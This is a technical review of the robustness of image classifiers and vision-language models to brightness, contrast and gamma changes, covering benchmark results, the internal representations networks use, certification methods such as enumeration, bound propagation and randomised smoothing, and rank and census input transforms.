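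Equalisation is more surprising, since it preserves the order of pixel values but lowered accuracy twice as much as extreme darkening. Colour may be part of the reason, because image software commonly equalises red, green and blue separately. Each channel then gets its own increasing function, which can shift the colour balance. These models do use colour, since converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Like ranking, equalisation also changes the spacing between brightness levels and amplifies faint noise in flat areas. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, which would require testing equalisation on greyscale images.

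Reversing the order of brightness values did more harm than darkening. Solarising inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold. At a threshold of 200 out of 255, it leaves most of a typical picture untouched but still lowered performance by 5.6 points, and at a threshold of 64 it lowered performance by about 10. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models are fragile to spatial changes because they process an image in small patches, and that brightness changes do less harm because they preserve local spatial relationships. This explains the small effect of darkening, but not the large effect of inversion, which also leaves every pixel in place.

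The inversion result has at least two other explanations. The models may depend on which side of an edge is brighter, which inversion reverses but darkening doesn't change. Or their training data may have included many dark photographs and few negatives. Both explanations predict the results in the table. Testing the models on an order-preserving change that is as rare in photographs as inversion could distinguish between them.

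### Answering without the image

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can often answer them from the text alone, in which case changing the image has little effect on its answers. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench, to about 41 percent, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, from 36 to about 24 percent.

They therefore also divide each loss by the benefit of having the image. Darkening still looks mild on this scale. The strongest darkening removed about 3 percent of the benefit on MMBench, compared with 17 percent for glass blur and 22 percent for inversion.

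The adjustment matters more when comparing the two benchmarks. Inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. The researchers take this as a sign that perception depends on absolute colour relationships and reasoning does not. But 1.4 points is 12 percent of what the image adds to the MMMU-Pro score. With the adjustment, the sevenfold difference between the benchmarks shrinks to less than twofold, so most of it reflects how little the MMMU-Pro answers depend on the images.

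Results for single models on MMMU-Pro are also noisy. Gemma-3-12B lost 3.7 points there at the mildest darkening, which, if real, would be a third of what it gains from having the images. But Qwen3-VL-4B's average score over all 133 changes was slightly higher than its score on the original images, and damaging the images is unlikely to have helped it.

### ImageNet-C and the early scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the benchmark that set the pattern for tests of this kind. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The rules discourage training on the same kinds of corruption, so that the benchmark measures how a network handles kinds it was not trained on.

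Because some kinds of damage are harder than others, the score compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each kind of damage c, it is

CE = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

A score of 57 means that a network's error rate is 57 percent of AlexNet's. If AlexNet made errors on 60 percent of the brightened images, a network with this score would make errors on about 34 percent. The next table gives each network's scores for brightness and contrast, along with its error rate on undamaged images, also as a percentage of AlexNet's.

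| Network | Undamaged images | Brightness | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 63 | 68 | 80 | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 59 | 61 | 74 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69 | 69 | 78 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 57 | 71 | 76.7 |

All four newer networks had their lowest of the 15 error scores on brightness, and those scores were close to the ones for undamaged images. They therefore kept nearly all of their lead over AlexNet on brightened pictures, but they lost part of it on low-contrast ones. ResNet-50, for example, made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on the originals and 71 percent as many at low contrast.

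Mathematically, batch normalisation with stored statistics should give no special protection against a gain or offset in a single image. The two versions of VGG-19 provide a rough check. The version with batch normalisation scored 7 points better on brightness and 6 points better on contrast, which is no more than its average improvement of 7.3 points over all 15 kinds of damage. This fits the mathematics, although a comparison of two networks is weak evidence.

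Judging by the adapted code in YAMLE, the brightness change can swap the order of two red values, and the contrast change gives each channel its own offset, so neither applies one increasing function to all the values of a colour photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the resulting images as lightly compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression alters pixel values slightly, which can reorder nearly equal values, and a strong contrast reduction leaves many values nearly equal.

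Comparing benchmarks by the names of their tests is risky. The "brightness" test in ImageNet-C makes images lighter, while the one in VLM-RobustBench makes them darker and a separate test makes them lighter. The benchmarks also use independently chosen severities. The lowest contrast is 0.05 in the ImageNet-C code and 0.1 in VLM-RobustBench.

An average over fixed severity levels can also miss failures. A network may classify a photograph correctly at all five brightness levels but fail at a level in between, or under a combination of gain and offset that neither the brightness test nor the contrast test includes. Finding such failures requires a search for the worst case.

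Hendrycks and Dietterich tested invariance more directly in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the brightness of a photograph changes gradually. The score is the probability that the predicted class changes between consecutive frames, whether or not the prediction was right.

### People and networks at low contrast

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three networks that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Their contrast test fits the strict definition of a monotonic transformation better than the one in ImageNet-C. They converted the images to greyscale and applied

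new value = cx + (1 − c)/2,

with c at 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1 percent. This shrinks every value towards mid-grey (0.5). There is only one channel, and no value can leave the permitted range, so only rounding breaks the definition. At 1 percent contrast, an 8-bit image has just three or four grey levels left.

In the contrast experiment, three observers each judged 160 pictures at every contrast level. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Each network's answer was the category whose ImageNet classes had the highest total probability.

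People were slightly more accurate than the networks, even though the networks had probably trained on colour versions of the same photographs, which came from the ImageNet training set. The gap was larger for blur, rotation and random noise added to every pixel. With only three observers and one brief viewing condition, the experiment is too small to measure the gap precisely. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network directly on low-contrast images, and it outperformed the observers at that task.

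The researchers excluded the roughly 5 percent of pictures whose average brightness was unusually high or low, because people's eyes adapt to the average brightness of the screen. The comparison therefore covers low contrast only in pictures of ordinary brightness.

The file format also affected the results. The pictures were first saved as JPEG files, and the contrast test was then repeated with PNG files, which lose nothing except through rounding. The networks did better on average with PNG, and so did people, by 2.68 percentage points. Part of what looked like difficulty with low contrast was therefore damage from compression. ImageNet-C has the same problem, since all of its images are JPEG files.

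Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, applied the same formula to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and tested eight networks at eleven contrast levels. Inception-V3 and three versions of VGG largely kept their accuracy down to 40 percent contrast, and Inception-V3 kept it down to 15 percent. Accuracy fell much faster in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

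This ranking seems to conflict with ImageNet-C, where ResNet-50 has a better contrast score than VGG-19. But an ImageNet-C score includes the errors a network makes even on unaltered images, and ResNet-50 makes fewer of those, while Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner measured how much of its own accuracy each network kept. The two tests also shrink pixel values towards different pivots, which matters because shrinking a dark photograph towards mid-grey makes it brighter, while shrinking it towards its own mean keeps it dark. It isn't clear whether these differences fully explain the disagreement.

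### Whether the damage is still new to the models

The first networks tested on ImageNet-C had trained only on the clean photographs in ImageNet, so the damage in the test images was new to them. Many later models train on enormous collections of images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these collections already contain most of the types of damage in ImageNet-C, so a good score may only show that a model was trained on similar damage.

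The paper that introduced LAION-C, a new benchmark of highly artificial distortions, presents three kinds of evidence about ImageNet-C. A search of LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C changes easily found similar pictures. The scores of 58 models on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C had levelled off. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two image collections produce similar activations in a network, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

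None of this evidence isolates brightness or contrast. The distance covers the whole benchmark, and high scores could also come from a real improvement in robustness. But the argument is probably stronger for brightness than for most of the other changes. People take photographs at night, in fog and against the sun, and upload faded scans. Even the original ImageNet varies in brightness, as the exclusions by Geirhos and colleagues illustrate. The small effect of darkening in VLM-RobustBench may therefore come from training on dark pictures, from the models' design, or from both. Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment that controls the training data, but not with a benchmark score alone.

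One of the six distortions in LAION-C divides the image into a grid and changes the luminance of the cells in a checkerboard pattern. Like a shadow across part of a scene, this is not a monotonic transformation of the whole image. Li and colleagues included it to test whether a model can adapt to local lighting, as human vision does.

They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models now match or outperform the best of these observers on the benchmark as a whole, whereas in the 2018 tests people were ahead on most distortions. However, the new result is about the six artificial distortions, so it does not show that current models would beat people at 5 percent contrast.

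### Networks can learn absolute brightness

Accuracy scores do not show whether a network discards brightness information or encodes it and then compensates for it. Some researchers have therefore examined networks' internal representations or given networks tasks that require brightness information.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, built a task in which the correct class depends on the brightness of a grey circle. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels and shows one circle on a black background, with 50 to 70 small squares of random brightness as distractions. The classes don't run in order from dark to light. Class 0, for example, covers the brightness ranges 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240, so a network can't solve the task by learning that brighter circles belong to a higher class.

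After training on 250,000 images, a network with four convolutional layers reached 98.2 percent accuracy, and a much smaller one, with two to six filters per layer, reached 91.7 percent. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 35 percent. The researchers then scrambled the positions of the pixels, so there was no circle to find. The large network still reached 97.6 percent, but the small one fell to 84.5 percent, which suggests it had used the shape to find the relevant pixels. Plots of the small network's fifth-layer activations showed that individual channels responded to particular ranges of brightness.

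Invariance to brightness would be a mistake in this task. A circle with a brightness of 190 belongs to class 2, but raising its brightness to 220 moves it to class 0. The experiment shows that ordinary convolutional networks can learn to depend on absolute brightness when the labels require it. It doesn't show that networks trained on photographs do so, since an object in a photograph usually has the same label in sunlight and in shade.

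### What the layers retain

Yan and Huang (2021), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, made two copies of each image with different contrast and passed both through a ResNet trained on photographs, keeping its weights fixed. They then fitted a linear formula to predict from the average activations which copy had more contrast. On images not used to fit the formula, the predictions were correct 100 percent of the time with ResNet-18 and 99.7 percent with ResNet-50. For brightness, the figures were 100 and 98.8 percent.

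The brightness result is unsurprising, and the researchers included it as a sanity check. A linear formula applied directly to the pixels also got 100 percent, since adding up the pixels is enough. For contrast, the same approach managed only 62 percent on new images. The algebra explains why. If the contrast of an image x changes by a factor a around its mean m, a linear score with weights w becomes

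a(w·(x − m)) + m·sum(w).

As the contrast a increases, the score rises for some pictures and falls for others, depending on the sign of w·(x − m). A ReLU removes this problem by setting negative values to zero. For the edge filter (−1, +1) with no bias, the average activation on the four-pixel image is 0.20, and at half the contrast it is 0.10. The average always rises with contrast, so even one layer of ordinary filters can make contrast easy to read.

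Yan and Huang also estimated which layers mattered most by multiplying the formula's weights by how much each layer's activations varied. For brightness, the early layers contributed most, and the contribution shrank in deeper layers. This fits the idea that a network registers brightness early and then normalises it. But the formula used all layers at once, so a later layer could get a low weight because it repeated information from an earlier one, not because the information was gone.

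Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner looked for where in a network contrast stops mattering. At every position in the image, they recorded which filter in a layer had the strongest activation, then checked how often it was the same filter at different contrast levels. They focused on pairs of levels at which the network predicted the same class. The table shows the proportion of positions where the strongest filter stayed the same, for the first five convolutional layers of five of their networks.

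| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Accuracy at reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 | Holds to 15 percent |
| VGG-19 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 | Holds to 40 percent |
| ResNet-101 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 | Falls quickly |
| GoogLeNet | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Falls quickly |
| AlexNet | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Falls quickly |

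Max-pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the highest activation in each small area. The four robust networks all have at least two convolutional layers before their first max-pooling step, and the other four have one. In the robust networks, the proportion was always lowest in the last layer before the first max-pooling step (layer 3 in Inception-V3 and layer 2 in VGG-19) and highest in layer 5. One hypothesis is that this early layer absorbs the variation in contrast and stops it from spreading to the rest of the network.

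ResNet-101 is a problem for this explanation because its accuracy falls quickly even though its fifth layer is more stable than VGG-19's (0.92 against 0.79). A stable winner in layer 5 is evidently not enough for robustness. The comparison also included only eight networks, three of them close relatives, and the networks differed in many ways besides the position of the first max-pooling step. The researchers ruled out depth and the number of operations as explanations, but testing their own explanation properly would require training two networks that differ only in the position of that step.

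The winner can also change for a simpler reason. With the contrast formula above, a first-layer filter returns

c(w·x) + ((1 − c)/2)·sum(w) + bias.

As c approaches zero, the first term vanishes, and the winner depends only on each filter's weight sum and bias, not on the picture. For example, on the pixels (0.2, 0.8), an edge filter (−1, +1) with no bias outputs 0.6, while an averaging filter (0.5, 0.5) with a bias of −0.2 outputs 0.3. At 10 percent contrast the pixels become (0.47, 0.53), and the edge filter's output falls to 0.06 while the averaging filter's stays at 0.3, so the winner changes. A low proportion in an early layer may therefore only mean that its filters react differently to flat grey, not that the layer is compensating for anything.

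Even a network's final scores keep a good deal of visual detail. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct 64 by 64 pixel images from only a classifier's logits, the class scores before they are converted into probabilities. They used two versions of a ResNet-152, one trained in the standard way and one trained to resist small image changes designed to mislead it. The reconstructions generally kept the original's colours, textures and background, but often lost its left-right orientation and the exact positions of objects.

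Four people judged which of two reconstructions was closer to the original, and they chose the one from the specially trained classifier 76.5 percent of the time. This more robust classifier had therefore kept more detail about the individual picture, which is further evidence that robustness does not require invariance. The reconstruction network can guess some colours from the class alone, since most lemons are yellow, but it could not reproduce a scene's particular colours if the classifier's scores were the same for every version of that scene.

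## Worst-case search and proofs over ranges of brightness, contrast and gamma

A search or a proof can cover a whole range of settings, while a benchmark with fixed severities tests only those severities. Covering a range is unusually practical for gain, offset and gamma changes because they have so few parameters. Gamma has one, a gain with an offset has two, and combining all of them takes three. By comparison, an attacker who can alter every value of a 32 by 32 colour photograph separately has 3,072 parameters to adjust.

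A linear classifier is the simplest case. Its margin is the score of the right class minus the score of the runner-up, so the label is right as long as the margin is positive. By the same algebra as for a single filter, the margin on the altered image ax + b is

a(w·x) + b·sum(w) + c.

Suppose w·x = 2, sum(w) = −3 and c = −0.5. The unaltered image has a margin of 1.5. Lowering the gain a or raising the offset b reduces the margin, so for a from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.2 to 0.2, the worst setting is a = 0.8, b = 0.2. The margin there is 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every other setting gives a larger margin, so this calculation proves that the label stays the same throughout both ranges. If b can go up to 0.4, the smallest margin is 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the proof fails.

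Random testing could easily miss that failure. With b from −0.2 to 0.4, the margin is negative for only 1/288 of the settings, in a triangle near the corner. A test of 100 random settings would miss that triangle about 71 percent of the time.

### What ReLU layers and clipping add

In a network with ReLUs, checking the corners is no longer enough. Suppose the margin at offset b is ReLU(b − 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − b) − 0.05. It is 0.25 at b = −0.2 and 0.05 at both b = 0 and b = 0.2, so the network is right on the original and at both ends of the range. But the margin is negative between b = 0.05 and b = 0.15, so the network is wrong there. A real network has thousands of ReLUs, and each adds a point where the margin can change direction.

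Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write a clipped value as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z is the value before clipping, so a method that can handle ReLUs can also handle clipping. For example, adding 0.7 to a pixel of 0.36 gives 1.06, and the formula returns 1.06 − 0.06 = 1.

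### Random and targeted searches

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) searched for failures in ordinary networks on 500 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. It compared random settings with two stronger searches, one of which uses the network's derivatives to find more damaging settings.

With offsets of up to 0.4 in either direction, the ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 74.4 percent to 19.6 percent under random search and 18.4 percent under the stronger searches. (The 19.6 percent is from the paper's results table; its text gives 21.8 percent.) With only this one parameter to vary, random search found nearly as many errors as the stronger searches. The choice of search mattered more when gains from 0.6 to 1.4 were added. On CIFAR-10, 21.0 percent of images were still classified correctly under random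 search, but only 9.6 percent under the stronger searches.

These figures look far worse than the benchmark results because a single bad setting counts as a failure. The test was also harsher than one using real image files, because Li and colleagues left out clipping. With the offset alone, the networks received values as high as 1.4 and as low as −0.4, which no ordinary photograph contains.

### Enumerating every 8-bit image

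Rounding makes a brute-force proof possible, because a continuous range of settings produces only finitely many different 8-bit images. Pei, Cao and colleagues used this idea to build a system called VeriVis, described in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017).

1. For each of the 256 pixel levels, find the gains at which its rounded result jumps to another level.
2. Sort all these gains. Between two neighbouring ones, every gain produces the same image.
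3. Run the network on one image from each interval.
4. If the answer never changes, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the image that changed it is a counterexample.

Gains from 0.5 to 2 produce at most 32,512 different images, and offsets from −100 to 100 levels produce 200 altered images. Neither number depends on the size of the photograph or the network. The procedure needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

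Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on ten images per transformation and counted the settings that changed the top label, whether or not the original label was right. The average count for gains ranged from 3,219 (Xception) to 8,596 (ResNet-50), or roughly 10 to 26 percent of the maximum. The same two networks had the lowest and highest average counts for offsets, about 22 and 43 of the 200. Five commercial image-recognition services had between 25 and 101. Ten images are too few to rank the systems, but enough to show that such failures weren't rare in 2017.

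These figures count failures. They do not measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a proof covers the whole range. For MobileNet, Pei and colleagues report the share of images that passed every setting of smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection (28.5 to 34.6 percent), but they do not report it for brightness or contrast.

They also report that exhaustive checking found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient-based search. This ratio overstates the advantage if the goal is only to decide whether an image is safe, because a single failure shows that it isn't. A more useful finding is that the offsets that fooled MobileNet on an example image followed no obvious pattern, so testing only the brightest and darkest settings would not have been reliable.

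On a laptop with a graphics card, checking one image with VGG-19 took 5 seconds for offsets and 225 seconds for gains. Checking combinations of the two takes much longer, because VeriVis tests every pairing. At VGG-19's speed of 5.9 milliseconds per image, testing 32,512 gains with 200 offsets would take nearly 11 hours for one photograph.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Another way to cover a continuous range is to calculate limits on what each unit can output, layer by layer, until they give a lower limit for the margin. The difficulty is that simple limits ignore how the units move together. Suppose the margin is

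ReLU(b + 0.2) − ReLU(b + 0.1) + 0.1

for b from −0.2 to 0.2. ReLU(b + 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.4, and ReLU(b + 0.1) between 0 and 0.3, so the margin is at least 0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2. This proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.1. If the software splits the range into four equal parts and bounds each one separately, it gets a lower limit of 0.1 in every part, which completes the proof.

Semantify-NN, software by Mohapatra and colleagues, adds a layer in front of the network that turns parameters, such as a gain and an offset, into the pixels of the altered image. It then uses an existing verifier to pass the parameter range through the enlarged network. The verifier bounds each unit by straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence between units. Finally, Semantify-NN splits the range where the bounds are too loose.

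Mohapatra and colleagues tested a lightness change on 200 images per network. Like the brightness change in ImageNet-C, it adds a fixed amount to grey pixels, but its effect on a coloured pixel depends on that pixel's values. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, letting every pixel vary independently gave an average proven range of only 0.00096 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra layer and splitting raised it to 0.273. A grid search found failures at 0.303 on average, leaving only a narrow gap unresolved. For a network that recognises German traffic signs, the proven range was 0.332 and the grid search found failures at 0.365. But each proof ruled out misclassification as only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the range that is safe against all classes may be narrower.

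Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that if one pass of such a verifier certifies a set of images, it must certify all their weighted averages. This is a serious obstacle for rotation, because the average of two rotated 3s can look like an 8. The obstacle is milder for monotonic transformations, because the average of two monotonic transformations of the same image is another monotonic transformation of that image, so averaging never reverses the order of two pixels.

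DeepG uses a different method for the same kind of proof. According to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), it first builds a simplified region of pixel space that contains every image the parameter range can produce, then uses a verifier called DeepPoly to bound the network's output over that region. The region also contains images that no setting produces, and the proof can fail if the network misclassifies one of them.

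Li and colleagues ran DeepG and Semantify-NN for comparison. For gains and offsets within 30 percent, DeepG certified at most 0.4 percent of MNIST images and none from CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Semantify-NN certified at most 74 percent on MNIST for gains within 5 percent and offsets within 0.5, and its proofs included clipping. A network may still classify images correctly when these systems can't certify them. An ordinary MNIST network labelled 93.2 percent of images correctly after the strongest search over a wider range, so much of the shortfall probably comes from loose bounds or the time limit.

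Training can make the bounds tighter. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trained networks to be easy to certify, then used FGV, a cruder but faster verifier, to check them on many small pieces of the range. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, this approach certified 94.2 percent of images, compared with 86.0 percent for DeepG, and ran more than 42,000 times as fast. Some of its other tests included brightness and contrast changes.

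### Randomised smoothing

TSS, the system of Li and colleagues, wraps the network in a new classifier that applies many random changes to the image and returns the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove robustness to an offset, for example, without tracking the network's layers.

1. Draw 100,000 random offsets from a bell curve centred on zero, and run the network on each altered copy.
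2. Calculate a lower limit for the share of the winning class that has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high.
3. Convert that share into a range of offsets that cannot change the winner.

Suppose 90 percent of the offsets give "dog", and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the ImageNet test. In the worst case, all the wrong answers come from the highest 10 percent of offsets, those above about 0.51. If the photograph is brightened by d, the total offsets are centred on d instead of zero. More than half of them stay below 0.51 as long as d does, so "dog" keeps its majority. The same argument holds for darkening. Certifying offsets of up to 0.4 requires the winning class to have a share of about 84 percent.

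Gain and offset together are harder because a gain also stretches any offset that came before it. Li and colleagues write the change as eᵏ(x + b) and prove that the label holds if

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e⁻ᵏτ))²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

σ and τ are the standard deviations of the random k and b, and p₁ and p₂ are limits on the shares of the top class and the runner-up, adjusted for the stretching. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The table compares the resulting certified accuracy with an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest search.

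| Change | Dataset | Range | Ordinary network after search | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | MNIST | ±0.5 | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Offset | CIFAR-10 | ±0.4 | 42.6% | 87.0% |
| Offset | ImageNet | ±0.4 | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| Gain and offset | MNIST | ±50%, ±0.5 | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| Gain and offset | CIFAR-10 | ±40%, ±0.4 | 9.6% | 82.4% |
| Gain and offset | ImageNet | ±40%, ±0.4 | 0.0% | 61.4% |

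Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly. The ImageNet classifier for offsets scored 72.2 percent, against 74.4 percent for the ordinary network. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because Li and colleagues also trained the underlying networks on randomly altered copies.

### Gamma and the problem of rounding

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, extended smoothing to gamma. Two gamma changes in a row multiply their exponents, since (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ), so they drew random exponents from a lopsided distribution of positive numbers, the Rayleigh distribution, with a median of 1. If the winning class has a share of at least p, the proof covers exponents between

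√(log p / log ½) and √(log(1 − p) / log ½).

A share of 0.9 gives a range from 0.39 to 1.82. The method certified 81 percent of CIFAR-10 images for exponents from 0.154 to 2.44, and 63 percent of ImageNet images for exponents from 0.1 to 2.68.

A search in steps of 0.01 also found that the smoothed classifier was about as robust as a network trained on gamma-altered images without smoothing. Most of the robustness came from the training, and smoothing made it possible to prove that robustness. The same may well be true of TSS.

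Those certificates assume exact arithmetic. In an 8-bit file, an exponent of 2 turns levels 0 to 11 into 0, and a later exponent of 0.5 can't separate them again, so the exponents no longer multiply. Muravev and Petiushko therefore added a second layer of smoothing with random pixel noise to absorb the rounding errors. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to between 13 and 20 percent for exponents from 0.71 to 1.33, and to between 18 and 33 percent for exponents from 0.86 to 1.15. One reason is that each random exponent needed 50 noisy copies, and the extra computation limited them to 20 or 40 exponents instead of 1,000. Their error limit also held in only 90 percent of cases, so they had to subtract about 11 percentage points from the winning class's share.

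Rounding is not a problem for enumeration, which depends on it. Pei and colleagues did not include gamma among their twelve transformations, but enumeration works for it too. As the exponent rises from 0.71 to 1.33, the rounded outputs for the 256 levels change about 10,000 times in total, so there are at most about 10,000 different images to check. Checking them all would take a tenth as many predictions as TSS uses for one certificate, and the result would be exact. For gain and offset together, VeriVis would need to check 6.5 million images, so smoothing is more attractive.

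### Exact guarantees, statistical guarantees and larger models

VeriVis, Semantify-NN and DeepG give deterministic guarantees, which hold as long as the software is correct. A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong (0.1 percent per image in TSS), and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The smoothed classifier must run the network many times for each photograph, and it sometimes gives no answer because the vote among those runs is too close. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) leaves probabilistic methods out of its comparisons as undesirable. Excluding them seems too strict for brightness and contrast, because TSS produced useful certificates on ImageNet, where the bound-based methods could not run.

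*Certified geometric robustness* (2026) presents Super-DeepG, a deterministic method that achieves significantly higher certified accuracy than FGV on networks without special geometric training. The comparison concerns geometric changes, so it is weak evidence about brightness or gamma.

The number of predictions required is an obstacle for vision-language models. If a model takes one second per answer, 100,000 answers take more than a day. Checking all 200 brightness offsets would take less than four minutes, so exact certificates for brightness are feasible even for very large models, provided that the same image always gets the same answer. Checking all the contrast gains would take about nine hours. Pei and colleagues skipped contrast on the commercial services because of the delays and the price, which would have been about $32 per image at $0.001 per query.

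Each of these certificates applies to only one image and covers only its stated family of changes. That family excludes a shadow across half the scene and most monotonic transformations, such as an S-shaped tone curve that darkens the dark tones and brightens the light ones. Enumerating every tone curve is impossible, because there are more than 10¹⁵² ways to map 256 levels to 256 levels without reversing the order of any two. Bound propagation could handle a smaller family, such as curves with adjustable heights at five fixed brightness levels and straight lines in between, because each pixel's new value then depends linearly on the five heights.

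## Experiments that feed networks ranks, local comparisons or normalised images

Ranking the pixels before the network receives them guarantees that no strictly increasing tone curve can affect its output. Other inputs provide only part of this guarantee but keep more of the image. In experiments, such inputs have sharply reduced the damage from the changes they were built to remove. However, they often lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and in a comparison of five street-scene networks, two did worse with them on average, including by far the best of the five.

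### Ranking the whole image

Histogram equalisation, a standard tool for improving dull photographs, produces almost the same values as ranking, but without sorting the pixels:

1. Count the pixels at each grey level.
2. For each level, add up the counts for that level and all darker ones.
3. Subtract the count of the darkest level, and divide by the number of pixels that are not at the darkest level.
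4. Multiply by 255 and round.

For the four-pixel image (0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64), step 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the ranks. The two methods differ when there are ties. For the values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), ranking gives the tied pixels 1/3 and equalisation gives them 2/3, because equalisation also counts pixels with the same value. Both results depend only on the order of the values, so they are exactly invariant to every strictly increasing function.

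This guarantee is limited in 8-bit files. If a greyscale photograph uses all 256 levels, the only strictly increasing function that maps them to the same 256 levels leaves every level unchanged. Any brightening or gamma change must therefore merge some levels, which changes the ranks. The effect is usually small. When levels 100 and 101 merge, the pixels at level 101 drop in rank by the share of pixels at level 100, which is about 0.4 percent for an average level. Clipping has a larger effect, because if a third of the pixels become pure white, the brightest of them can drop in rank by a third of the scale.

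The same reasoning shows that ranking removes little information from a large image. The ranks show which pixels share a grey level and how the groups are ordered. Restoring the photograph would only require knowing which of the 256 levels were in use, which takes one bit per level, or 256 bits. A 224 by 224 greyscale picture contains about 400,000 bits. The loss is proportionally larger for small images. Yilmaz (2026) calculates in *ArrowFlow* that the order of 64 different values can carry at most about 296 bits, whereas 64 8-bit pixels can carry 512.

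The ranked picture may still be harder for a network to use, because ranking removes information about how bright everything is and how large each step in brightness is. An edge between two nearly equal greys can then look as strong as the edge of a white door in a dark wall.

As with standardisation, an engineer can rank the three channels of a colour image together or separately. Ranking them together preserves comparisons between red and blue, while ranking them separately makes the input invariant to more kinds of change but discards the overall tint.

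### Comparing each pixel with its neighbours

A shadow across half the scene can change every rank in an image. Zabih and Woodfill introduced two transforms in 1994 that avoid most of this problem by comparing each pixel only with those in a small window around it. The rank transform counts how many of these neighbours are darker than the centre. The census transform records each comparison separately, as 1 if the neighbour is darker and 0 otherwise.

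The table gives a worked example for a 3 by 3 window with a centre value of 0.36. A gamma change with an exponent of 0.5 raises that value to 0.6.

| Neighbour | Value | Value after the gamma change | Census bit before | Census bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Top | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
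| Bottom left | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The census code is 11010100 and the rank transform gives 4 both times. Any other strictly increasing function would also leave them unchanged, as long as it is the same for all pixels within a window. If a shadow with a straight vertical edge halves the brightness of the left side of a picture, the codes can change only in the two columns of pixels next to that edge, which are less than 1 percent of the columns in a picture 224 pixels wide.

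Local binary patterns, a common description of texture, use the same comparisons the other way round, with a 1 for every neighbour at least as bright as the centre. Read clockwise from the top left, the window above gives 00111100. With the eight positions weighted 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, the code is 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60. Software then counts how often each of the 256 codes occurs in a region. The code contains the same information as the census code, so it has the same invariances.

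These code numbers are awkward inputs for a network because adjacent numbers can represent very different results. Codes 127 and 128, for example, differ on all eight comparisons. Eight separate channels of zeros and ones, one for each comparison, would be a more sensible input.

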